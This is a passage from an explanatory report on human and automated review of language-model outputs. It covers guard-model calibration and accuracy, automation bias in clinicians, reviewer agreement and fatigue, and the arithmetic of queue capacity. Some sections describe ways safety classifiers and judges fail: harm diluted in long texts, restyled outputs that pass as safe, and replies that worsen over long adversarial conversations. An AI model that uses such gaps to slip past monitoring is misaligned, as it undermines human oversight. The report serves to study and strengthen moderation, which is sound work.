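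*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy in guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. For Meta's original Llama Guard, the gap averaged 32 percentage points across answers from ten models, ranging from about 11 to 49 depending on which model wrote the answers. The best of three standard corrections reduced the average only to 29 points.

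Errors of that size would make a threshold of 0.5% meaningless. Even a well-calibrated score is hard to verify at such low values. If a moderator finds 5 harmful outputs among 1,000 with similar scores, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%. In the worked example, the system should release outputs whose true rate is at the bottom of that range, send those in the middle to reviewers and, if it had no reviewers, block those at the top.

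### Selective classification and learning to defer

Selective classification uses classifiers that can decline to decide. Its best-known rule comes from Chow (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) presents the rule this way: the classifier should decline to decide when *p* lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. The cost rule above gives the same result when both kinds of mistake cost 1.

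Chow's rule has the same weakness as the cost rule. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. A developer can instead choose the threshold directly from results. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a language model moderates content and passes a case to a person when its estimated reliability falls below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold on separate labelled data, weighing reviewers' time against uncaught mistakes. This works with uncalibrated scores, provided that the labelled data resemble the developer's live traffic.

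Better scores can greatly reduce the number of cases people need to see. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) measured the share of cases a system could decide alone with at least 95% accuracy. The share was close to zero when the system used a language model's own stated probabilities, but 42% when it used a calibrated score built from other signals. Lowering the accuracy requirement to 90% raised the calibrated score's share to 57.5%. The sample was balanced, so the shares could be quite different in traffic where harm is rare.

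In learning to defer, the algorithm can pass a case to a person for a fixed penalty and then learn from the answer. The answer can improve later decisions as well as settle the present case, so it may be worth reviewing an output with an estimated probability of harm below 0.5% if the estimate is very uncertain. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* criticises fixed thresholds for ignoring both this uncertainty and changes in how many reviews people can do.

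### How accurate the classifiers are

Recent tests found that performance varies widely between guard models, and just as widely for a single model across different texts. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 classifiers in 13 language settings, using rules taken from AI regulations and official guidance. Five language models labelled the items, and human annotators agreed with about 82% of the labels in a sample.

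On plainly worded requests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard had a recall of 94% and flagged 27% of harmless requests. On deliberately borderline replies, its recall fell to 44%, though it flagged almost no harmless ones. The researchers gave it the relevant rule with each item, an advantage over most of the other models, which had to rely on their built-in categories. OpenAI's hosted moderation model had a recall of 1% or less, but this is a poor guide to its usual performance because some of the rules concern the duties of AI developers, which its 13 categories don't cover. On older multilingual test sets, the hosted model's average F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.57.

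A classifier that works in English may fail almost completely in another language. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,341 texts in Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore, and translated them into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. At its default settings, Amazon's moderation service scored an F1 of 67 out of 100 in Singlish and less than 1 in Chinese and Tamil. About 77% of the texts were unsafe, so a filter that flagged everything would have scored about 87, higher than any of the 13 systems tested. The low scores therefore come much more from missing harmful texts than from flagging safe ones.

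False alarms are common too. Most of the systems that Chua and colleagues tested treated a Singlish expression of frustration about jumping onto a railway track as a serious sign of self-harm. *Bielik Guard* (2026) found that multilingual guard models wrongly flagged 16 to 17% of Polish prompts. *Exstill* (2026) reports a company's test of its own guard models against competitors in six languages. In that test, gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 18 to 29% of harmless items. The testing company's own larger model flagged about 10%, but that figure needs independent confirmation.

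Guard models can also miss harm in long texts. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short harmful passages in harmless text from Wikipedia. As the total length rose from about 250 to 33,000 words, recall fell by an average of 50 percentage points across 15 guard model configurations. When the researchers filled the whole text with copies of the harmful passage, recall fell by only 18 points, so most of the loss came from the harmful part being a smaller share of the text. Checking a long text in pieces helped considerably, but it could miss harm that becomes apparent only when someone reads the pieces together.

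The table gives recall followed by the false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that the model flagged, both in percent.

| Guard model | Plain requests (Zhao and colleagues) | Borderline replies (Zhao and colleagues) | 250 words (Chen and colleagues) | 33,000 words (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 94 / 27 | 44 / 0 | 84 / 19 | 69 / 20 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B) | 44 / 6 | 3 / 0 | 88 / 15 | 33 / 5 |
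| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 30 / 4 | 3 / 13 | 56 / 7 | 7 / 1 |

Qwen3Guard also has a middle label, "controversial", which a developer could use to select texts for human review. In the 250-word test, counting this label as unsafe gave a recall of 88% and a false positive rate of 15%, while counting it as safe gave 57% and 4%. If only the controversial texts went to reviewers, they would therefore see 31% of the harmful texts and 12% of the harmless ones.

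Results also vary between classifiers for conversations with several turns. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) measured how often a classifier gives a harmful conversation a higher score than a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On conversations written by people, the result was 0.695 for a small version of Llama Guard 3 and 0.997 for Qwen3Guard.

The base rate can also change during a conversation. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026), a simulated user pressed three open models for harmful help. Llama Guard 4 rated 85 to 100% of the models' first replies as safe, but only 15 to 44% of those about fifty replies later. No person checked these ratings, and the test used only two opening prompts. In later turns, the user's messages often looked safe while the model's replies kept getting worse,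 so a developer that scores only prompts could miss much of the harm. Sampling more heavily from late turns would help find it.

### Language models as a second filter

Large language models can apply a developer's written policy, but running one on every item may be too slow or expensive. Some companies therefore use a cheaper filter first. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a video platform where a small model filters out low-risk videos and a larger one examines the rest. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Google that groups similar advertisements and has a language model review one from each group. The system cut the number of reviews more than a thousandfold and found twice as many violations as an older model.

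The second filter can also go between the classifier and the human reviewers. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) suggests this for queues of mostly harmless items, and advises against sending an appeal to the same language model that made the original decision. The extra filter reduces the number of harmless items people review, but each filter also misses some harmful ones. In the clinic's original example, the classifier flagged 65 answers, 16 of them harmful. If a language model passed on 90% of the harmful answers and 10% of the harmless ones, the moderator would receive about 19 answers, three-quarters of them harmful, but overall recall would fall from 80% to 72%.

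Google Cloud recommends using a fast Gemini model as a filter and describes the chance of missed harm as "extremely rare". Independent tests of other language model judges, which rate outputs as harmful or harmless, are less encouraging. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), four judges were on average only slightly more accurate than chance on 6,642 human-labelled outputs from adversarial tests. Another judge had already marked all of these outputs as harmful, so the set contained few of the obvious refusals that judges usually get right, and the study couldn't measure how much harm that judge had missed. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) did measure misses, and found that changing only the style of an output could increase by up to 24 percentage points the share of harmful outputs that a judge passed as safe.

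### Putting the queue in order

Review order matters when an answer has already reached the user, because the harm may continue until someone acts. *TAR on Social Media* (2021) proposes adapting a method from legal document searches, in which software shows reviewers the most important documents first. A moderation queue can rank items by the likelihood of harm (*p*) times its severity (*M*). If *M* is 1,000 for suicide instructions and 10 for insults, an answer with a 5% chance of containing suicide instructions scores 50 and comes before an answer with a 60% chance of being an insult, which scores 6.

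Answers that the product hasn't shown yet should be ranked differently for review, because the system can block them without a reviewer. Reviewing one saves the smaller of *pM*, the expected harm from showing it, and (1 − *p*)*B*, the expected loss from blocking it, minus the cost of the review. An answer that is 99% likely to give a dangerous dose should go to the top of the queue if the patient has already read it, but the system should block it without review if the product hasn't shown it yet.

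## How accurately people judge the outputs they review

Reviewers miss some harmful outputs and block some harmless ones, although the cost rule for choosing which outputs to review assumed that they are always right. Reviewer sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that a reviewer recognises as harmful when they see them. A developer can measure it by giving reviewers outputs it already knows to be harmful or harmless.

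### The steps of a review

Suppose the clinic's model drafts the reply "You can take both medicines tonight at your usual dose." The nurse has to read the draft with the patient's question and record, apply the clinic's rule on dosing advice, and check the dose against a reliable source. Then she sends, corrects or blocks the draft, or escalates it to a pharmacist.

A person reviewing a model's dosage advice without the patient's record can't see that the patient has kidney disease and that the usual dose is dangerous. Missing context is a common problem in moderation too. In *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), 16,221 people gave 501,540 ratings of comments. In 27% of the ratings, people said that whether to remove the comment depended on the context.

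Vague rules cause problems even when reviewers have the full context. The raters found a comment at least slightly toxic in 48% of cases but wanted it removed in only 15%, so an instruction to "remove toxic content" would leave reviewers to decide for themselves which comments to remove. A rule also has to specify what the reviewer is judging. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), one person marked 161 request-response pairs as harmful and another marked 103. They disagreed mostly about malicious requests that had received safe responses.

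A nurse with no time or reference material to check a dose can only judge whether the answer sounds right, and language models write fluently even when they are wrong. Reviewers without the relevant expertise have a similar problem. A general moderator can recognise an insult but probably not a wrong dose. Having reviewers escalate the cases they are unsure about doesn't solve this, because a convincing wrong answer may leave them feeling sure.

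### Automation bias

People who trust a machine's output too readily may follow bad advice, or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it.

The experiment closest to the clinic's arrangement is a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025). According to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Epocrates reports that the physicians sent 35 to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 physicians dealt with the errors inadequately. If that range applies to each error, reviewer sensitivity was only 25 to 35%. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

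Training in the weaknesses of language models doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The group whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% in the group with error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

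If the errors affected only the three flawed cases, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. It may have been larger among physicians who read the bad advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Haste probably doesn't explain the whole loss, because the physicians had more than twelve minutes per case. The comparison group had good advice on every case, so part of the gap could come from missing that help rather than from being misled.

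*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below baseline.

Wrong suggestions mislead experienced reviewers less often than inexperienced ones, but still often. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

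*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task, or experts doing an unfamiliar task. The four that found no automation bias all used experts doing tasks that fitted their work.

The experiments by Biro and colleagues and in Pakistan weaken that explanation, because their participants were physicians doing familiar work, although their mistakes couldn't harm real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real consultations, in which researchers couldn't tell from physicians' notes which physicians had help from a chatbot. This suggests the physicians weren't copying the chatbot, but the comparison didn't test whether they would notice its errors.

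### When a person improves on the model

Human review can also make a good system's results worse. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomised 50 physicians to work with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who used it gained almost none of its advantage.

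*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that each tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

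The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same research group:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
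| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest this is because people who are good at a task also know better when to distrust the AI. In the hotel task, people presumably overruled some correct verdicts and accepted some wrong ones.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same research in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and offer a less pessimistic reading. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case, so most participants had little chance to discover when the AI was unreliable. When participants saw the AI's explanations but got no such feedback, people and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), although the uncertainty range included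 zero. None of the experiments varied only the feedback, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do.

Vaccaro and colleagues covered research published up to June 2023, and their results concern average performance. A nurse who unnecessarily changes several correct drafts but stops one fatal dose may lower average accuracy and still be worth employing. To judge whether she is, the clinic would need to count serious errors separately, with and without her review.

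### Disagreement about what is harmful

Sensitivity is easy to define when the correct verdict is clear, as it usually is for a drug dose. It is harder to define for hate speech or bad advice about a disability, because competent reviewers often disagree on the verdict.

The percentage of cases on which two reviewers agree can be misleading when harm is rare. Suppose that two moderators each mark 20 of 1,000 outputs as harmful, but only 10 are the same outputs. They agree on 980 of the 1,000, or 98%. Two people marking 20 outputs each at random would agree on about 96%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the reviewers achieve:

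κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is about 0.49, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement and works with more than two raters.

*DisaBench* (2026), a test of harm to disabled people, had raters judge 525 pairs of prompts and responses. The raters disagreed on 143 pairs, and their average kappa was 0.31. Another rater settled the disputed pairs and labelled 57 of them (40%) as harmful, compared with 17.5% of the pairs on which the raters had agreed. A developer that discarded the disputed pairs to get cleaner data would have lost almost half of all the harmful ones. However, someone else might have labelled the disputed pairs differently.

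Agreement also varies by type of prompt. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared human labels with a language model's across South Asian languages and found a kappa of 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. A single average would not show which labeling rules need work.

Some disagreements between reviewers matter much less than others. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people used a five-point scale to rate how harmful responses were. Their agreement, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.53 for responses from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.82 for those from GPT-4o. They most often disagreed over whether a response was a complete refusal or a harmless answer, and a reviewer would release either.

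Replacing human reviewers with language models doesn't eliminate disagreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of models gave conflicting safety labels to 10 to 20% of samples from one dataset.

### Rare harm and tired reviewers

People are more likely to miss things that seldom appear. Researchers have studied this mostly with images, such as X-rays of luggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target was cut from 50% to 1%.

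*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one (*g* = −1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. Professionals showed the effect about as strongly as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

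A simplified calculation shows why people might shift this way. Assume that harmful outputs look more suspicious than harmless ones on average, by two standard deviations, and that both follow a bell curve. A reviewer with a neutral standard misses 16% of harmful outputs and wrongly blocks 16% of harmless ones. If she raises her standard by three-quarters of a standard deviation, those figures become 40% and 4%. For 1,000 outputs, 20 of them harmful, the mistakes are:

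| Standard | Harmful outputs missed | Harmless outputs blocked | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3 | 156 | 159 |
| Stricter | 8 | 39 | 47 |

Under the stricter standard, the reviewer is right much more often, but she also lets through more than twice as many harmful outputs. A manager who judges reviewers by overall accuracy would see this as an improvement.

The effect could be worst in the random samples that developers use to estimate how many harmful answers a classifier misses. In the clinic's flagged queue, about one answer in four was harmful, but the moderator found only 4 harmful answers among 1,000 unflagged ones. If she recognised 60% of the harmful answers in that sample, the classifier missed about 620 harmful answers that month, not 370, and its recall was 72% instead of 81%.

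Text reviewers may not behave like baggage screeners. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people sorted ambiguous items into categories without learning whether they were right. As a category became rarer, people sometimes widened it. A moderator who sees little real hate speech might therefore begin to flag rudeness, which would increase false alarms rather than misses.

Inattention seems to explain many of the misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most misses of the rare targets to drifting attention. The same could plausibly happen to a moderator late in a monotonous shift, but the study didn't measure fatigue.

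The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between searches with and without time limits, though the timed tasks may have been easier. A review of automation bias by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), cited in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), found that people were especially likely to skip independent checks under mental load. A busy nurse might therefore rely more on a model's draft when she has the least opportunity to correct it.

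### What helps reviewers

Good evidence supports giving reviewers the source material. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the whole task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as checking becomes harder. For the clinic, this means showing the nurse the patient's medication list and the relevant dosing table beside the draft, because a link to a 90-page manual would give her access to the information without making the draft easy to check.

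Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. This adds little work for a moderator if the software hides the classifier's score until she has decided. It adds more when the model has written the answer, because a nurse reviewing the draft must first work out her own answer, so the draft saves her less time. Careful checking already takes up some of the time saved. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes how errors and unnecessary details in AI drafts can leave physicians with more editing.

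Explanations alone don't reliably help people judge outputs. Vaccaro and colleagues found that they had no significant effect on average. But *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning did better than those who saw its standard output. Such reasoning may help a specialist find a mistake but simply reassure someone who can't check it.

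Warnings can direct reviewers' attention to doubtful cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, which the researchers calculated from the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw neither. The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues. If the three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light could also make the reviewer less careful.

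Planted test items measure reviewers' sensitivity and can improve it. Airport security systems insert fake weapons into luggage images and reveal them to the screener afterwards. Poor monthly results can lead to extra training. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on 102 students, who looked for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback, in which the T appeared far more often, improved detection in the ordinary displays without a detectable increase in false alarms.

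In a later experiment, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real one. Planting obvious insults may therefore do little to help a moderator notice a wrong dose. False alarms were more of a problem in earlier work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a series of seven attempted remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

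Berger and colleagues found that people got better results when they learned the correct answers, but Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every case increased people's tendency to miss rare targets, probably because it kept confirming that no target was present. Planted items may resolve this conflict, because feedback on a set with many harmful outputs could show reviewers where the model fails without leading them to expect almost no failures. Nobody appears to have tested this combination of planted items and feedback on language model outputs.

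Small test sets give only rough measurements. A reviewer who catches 40 of 50 planted errors has a measured sensitivity of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%, so it would be unfair to discipline her for scoring lower than a colleague who caught 43. A developer should also include harmless items in the test, since a reviewer who blocked everything would catch every error.

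Having two people review each output can help if they make different mistakes. If each independently catches 70% of harmful outputs, and either can block an output, together they catch 91%. The second reviewer adds nothing if both miss the same difficult cases. Two nurses who trust the same fluent draft, for example, are hardly independent. Becker and colleagues note that studies disagree on whether double review reduces misses of rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases were no better than double screening. Even when a second review doesn't catch more harmful outputs, it reveals unclear rules, which managers can discuss with reviewers and revise.

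Specialists are necessary for outputs that a general moderator can't judge, and junior staff and non-specialists accept wrong AI advice more often. But even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, so a clinic that hires a pharmacist to review outputs should still test how accurately the pharmacist judges them.

### Harm to the reviewers

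Moderators who read threats, abuse and descriptions of violence all day can become ill. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) cites research that found symptoms resembling post-traumatic stress disorder among Facebook's paid moderators. It also suggests that moderating more can make people more biased about what they see. If so, overexposure would harm both reviewers and the quality of their reviews.

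A developer can reduce reviewers' exposure to disturbing material by letting software block outputs that are almost certainly harmful, provided no user has seen them yet. This also fits the cost rule. But the methods that improve accuracy can increase exposure, because double review shows each disturbing output to two people and planted items add more such outputs. Developers can limit the added exposure by planting mostly factual errors, such as wrong doses, and little violent material.

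*HateBuffer* (2025) modifies hateful text before moderators read it. Softer wording could hide the detail that decides the case, such as whether a remark is a threat or a crude joke, so moderators still need a way to open the original.

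## How review capacity limits what gets checked

The clinic's moderator could finish her queue because a small website produces few flags, but a popular chatbot can easily produce more flags than its developer's staff can read. Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000,000 outputs a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. If its classifier has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs, it flags 900 harmful outputs and 19,980 harmless ones. Its precision is 4.3%, meaning that 4.3% of the 20,880 flagged outputs are harmful.

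A reviewer who takes one minute per flag and spends six hours a day on the queue clears 360 flags a day. Reviewing every flag would take 58 reviewers. The developer has 20, who can review 7,200 flags a day, or 34% of the total. If they pick flags at random, about 310 of the outputs they read will be harmful. At 85% sensitivity, they will recognise 264 of those.

| What happens to the harmful outputs | Number per day |
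|---|---|
| The classifier doesn't flag them | 100 |
| The classifier flags them, but nobody reviews them | 590 |
| A reviewer reads them and passes them as harmless | 46 |
| A reviewer catches them | 264 |

The general formula is:

share caught = recall × coverage of flags × reviewer sensitivity

Here the product is 0.90 × 0.345 × 0.85, or about 26%. Coverage in this formula means the share of *harmful* flags that reviewers check, which equals the share of all flags they check if they pick flags at random.

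The formula leaves out the harmless outputs that reviewers block by mistake. The twenty reviewers read about 6,890 harmless outputs a day. If they block 5% of these, they block about 344 harmless outputs a day, more than the number of harmful outputs they catch.

### Which factor to improve

The three factors multiply, so the lowest one, coverage, has the most room for improvement. Full coverage would raise the daily catch from 264 to 765, while perfect reviewers would raise it to only 310 and perfect recall with no extra false alarms to 293.

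Hiring more reviewers is an expensive way to raise coverage. Each extra reviewer catches about 13 more harmful outputs a day, or one for every 27 minutes of reviewing. Cutting the average review from 60 seconds to 45 would raise the daily catch to 352 if reviewers stayed as accurate, but there would be no gain if the faster pace lowered their sensitivity from 85% to 64%.

A classifier with half the false positive rate and the same recall would raise the catch to 506, as much as 18 extra reviewers would. Lowering the existing classifier's threshold would reduce the catch. If a lower threshold raised recall to 95% but doubled the false positive rate to 4%, the classifier would flag 40,910 outputs. The team would cover only 18% of them, and the catch would fall to 142.

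Developers can also reduce the time reviewers spend on each flag. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) describes grouping near-duplicate social media posts so that one decision covers them all, and finding the part of a video that may break a rule so that the reviewer doesn't have to watch all of it. A chatbot's developer could group near-identical answers and highlight the suspicious sentence in a long one. If each decision settled two flags on average, reviewers would catch twice as many problems. But grouping works better for insults than for medical advice, because the same sentence about a dose can be safe for one patient and unsafe for another.

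### Reviewing the highest scores first

The cheapest improvement is usually to change the order of the queue, since the classifier has already produced the scores. Suppose the flags fall into three bands (the split is invented):

| Classifier score | Flags | Harmful | Precision | Harmful outputs one reviewer catches per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 450 | 22.5% | 69 |
| Middle | 5,200 | 250 | 4.8% | 15 |
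| Low | 13,680 | 200 | 1.5% | 4 to 5 |

Twenty reviewers working down from the high band would finish the high and middle bands. They would see 700 of the 900 harmful flags and catch 595, more than twice as many as if they took flags at random. Even six reviewers working in this order would catch more harmful flags than twenty reviewers taking them at random. Finishing the low band would take 38 more reviewers, who would catch only 170 more harmful flags.

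The improvement depends on the scores being informative. Ordering by score also changes which harms reviewers miss. Random selection gives every kind of flagged harm a 34% chance of review, while strict ordering excludes any kind that always scores low. If the classifier scores Tamil abuse lower than English abuse, for instance, reviewers may never see a Tamil example and so never learn of the problem.

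Facebook has faced the same trade-off. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes the company's simulator for its review queues. The simulator can rank posts by a "review value" based on predicted views, severity and review time, so that reviewers prevent as much harm as possible per minute. Most chatbot answers have one reader, so a developer would mainly weigh severity against review time.

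Makhijani and colleagues warn that a queue can go unreviewed if its reviewers can also work on a queue with higher priority. They compared strict ranking of three groups of queues with a system that reserved 40% of selections for the group containing fewer high-value posts. Strict ranking achieved a higher total review value when reviewers were scarce, but the reserved shares did better when there were more reviewers. In another simulation, they gave extra weight to posts about civic matters, health and COVID. A fairly small weight achieved at least half of the possible gain in coverage of those topics and modestly reduced overall coverage.

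The best order also depends on how busy the reviewers are. The cost rule for selecting outputs treated the burden of a review as fixed, but *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a study of systems that pass decisions to busy experts, treats it as dependent on the queue. One more borderline answer adds little burden when a reviewer is idle, but in a long queue it may delay everything behind it. A developer could therefore send more borderline answers in quiet hours and fewer in busy ones.

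The cost rule also assumes that reviewers are always right, as does a method from Meta described in *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024). In the worked example, this assumption would make the estimate of what reviewers catch 18% too high.

### Why a busy queue is slow

The figure of 58 reviewers matches a day's flags to a day's work, but it ignores waiting time. In the simplest queueing model, one reviewer handles flags that arrive at random moments and take varying lengths of time. The average time from flag to decision is then:

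average time in the system = average review time / (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a reviewer's working time spent on flags. With one-minute reviews, the average delay is 5 minutes at 80% utilisation, 20 minutes at 95% and 100 minutes at 99%. The delay grows this fast because a reviewer can't save up idle minutes for the next burst of flags. At 100%, the queue never reaches a stable length. If the twenty reviewers in the example tried to work through every flag, their backlog would grow by 13,680 a day, and after a week it would take them 13 days to clear.

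Reviewers who share a queue decide flags much sooner. Under the same assumptions, twenty reviewers sharing one queue at 95% utilisation would decide a flag in less than two minutes on average. If the developer split them into twenty single-language queues, each just as busy, the average would return to 20 minutes. The single-reviewer formula therefore best fits small languages and rare specialisms.

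Large teams also slow down when they have almost no spare time. Makhijani and colleagues simulated moving one queue to a reviewing centre in Texas with 1,660 reviewer hours available. The move raised the workload by about 3%, from 1,601 hours to 1,653, and utilisation from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average time to a decision rose about sevenfold, from 3 minutes to 22. Facebook uses simulations because the textbook formulas assume steady arrivals and enough staff, and its system has neither.

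Shifts can cause long delays even when total capacity is sufficient. If all 58 reviewers worked the same six hours while flags arrived evenly around the clock, they would clear each day's flags, but the average flag would wait nine hours. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) similarly distinguishes balancing people's work over a month from balancing it every day, so it limits each expert's cases per batch, such as a day's work. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) instead uses long-run limits and learns what each person or model is good at as the work proceeds. Long-run limits suit a backlog that can wait, but they could let flags pile up on a bad day.

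Some harms happen within minutes, before a reviewer reads the flagged answer. A patient can take a double dose, or a person in crisis can act on encouragement to hurt himself. Holding flagged answers until someone reviews them would prevent this, but in the example about 96% of the people delayed would be waiting for a harmless answer. A lone reviewer would also have to be idle a fifth of the time to keep the average wait to five minutes. For urgent categories, a developer will usually do better to block the answer automatically and show prepared safety information.

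A separate, faster queue helps with cases that need a person. OpenAI's job notice *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* describes a team that works around the clock on the highest-priority cases. Makhijani and colleagues tested a less strict version, in which a post's priority was its probability of being escalated plus a term that grew as it waited. When they gave waiting time more weight, fewer posts missed their deadline, but urgent posts took longer.

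Published response times may be too coarse to show whether review is fast enough for such harms. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI reports median times in hours, and "0 Hours" means between 1 and 30 minutes. A median also doesn't show how long the slowest cases took.

### How many clean checks rule out a rare harm

The team also spends time on random checks to measure what the classifier misses, and it needs many of them when the harm is rare.

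If reviewers check *n* random outputs and find no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − *r*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*rn*), which drops to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. At a higher rate, reviewers would probably have found at least one failure.

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 checks that find no failures. The twenty reviewers would need 42 working days for this and couldn't review any flags during that time. If they recognise only 85% of failures, they need about 353,000 checks. Even reviewers who catch every failure would need about 474,000 checks if one of the outputs they checked was a failure.

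Smaller samples can't track changes in recall quickly. The chatbot's unflagged outputs include 100 harmful ones a day, about 1 in 9,800. Reviewing a daily sample of 1,000 takes nearly three of the twenty reviewers, and the sample contains no harmful outputs on nine days out of ten. If the classifier's recall fell to 80%, the number of missed harmful outputs would double, but the sample would still contain none on about eight days out of ten. The developer would need months of results to detect the change with confidence.

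Checking more outputs from just below the threshold makes the search more efficient. Suppose 60 of the 100 missed outputs are among the highest-scoring 5% of unflagged ones. Reviewers would find one in about every 800 there, compared with one in 9,800 overall. The developer can still estimate the total if it corrects for sampling that group more heavily. But an output with a wrong dose may score close to zero, so some checks have to cover the whole range. The result also applies only to the period sampled, so finding no problems one month doesn't rule out a new kind of misuse later.

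### How many moderators companies have

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the main source of published figures on moderation staff. It requires online services to publish moderation data at least once a year, and the largest ones twice, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

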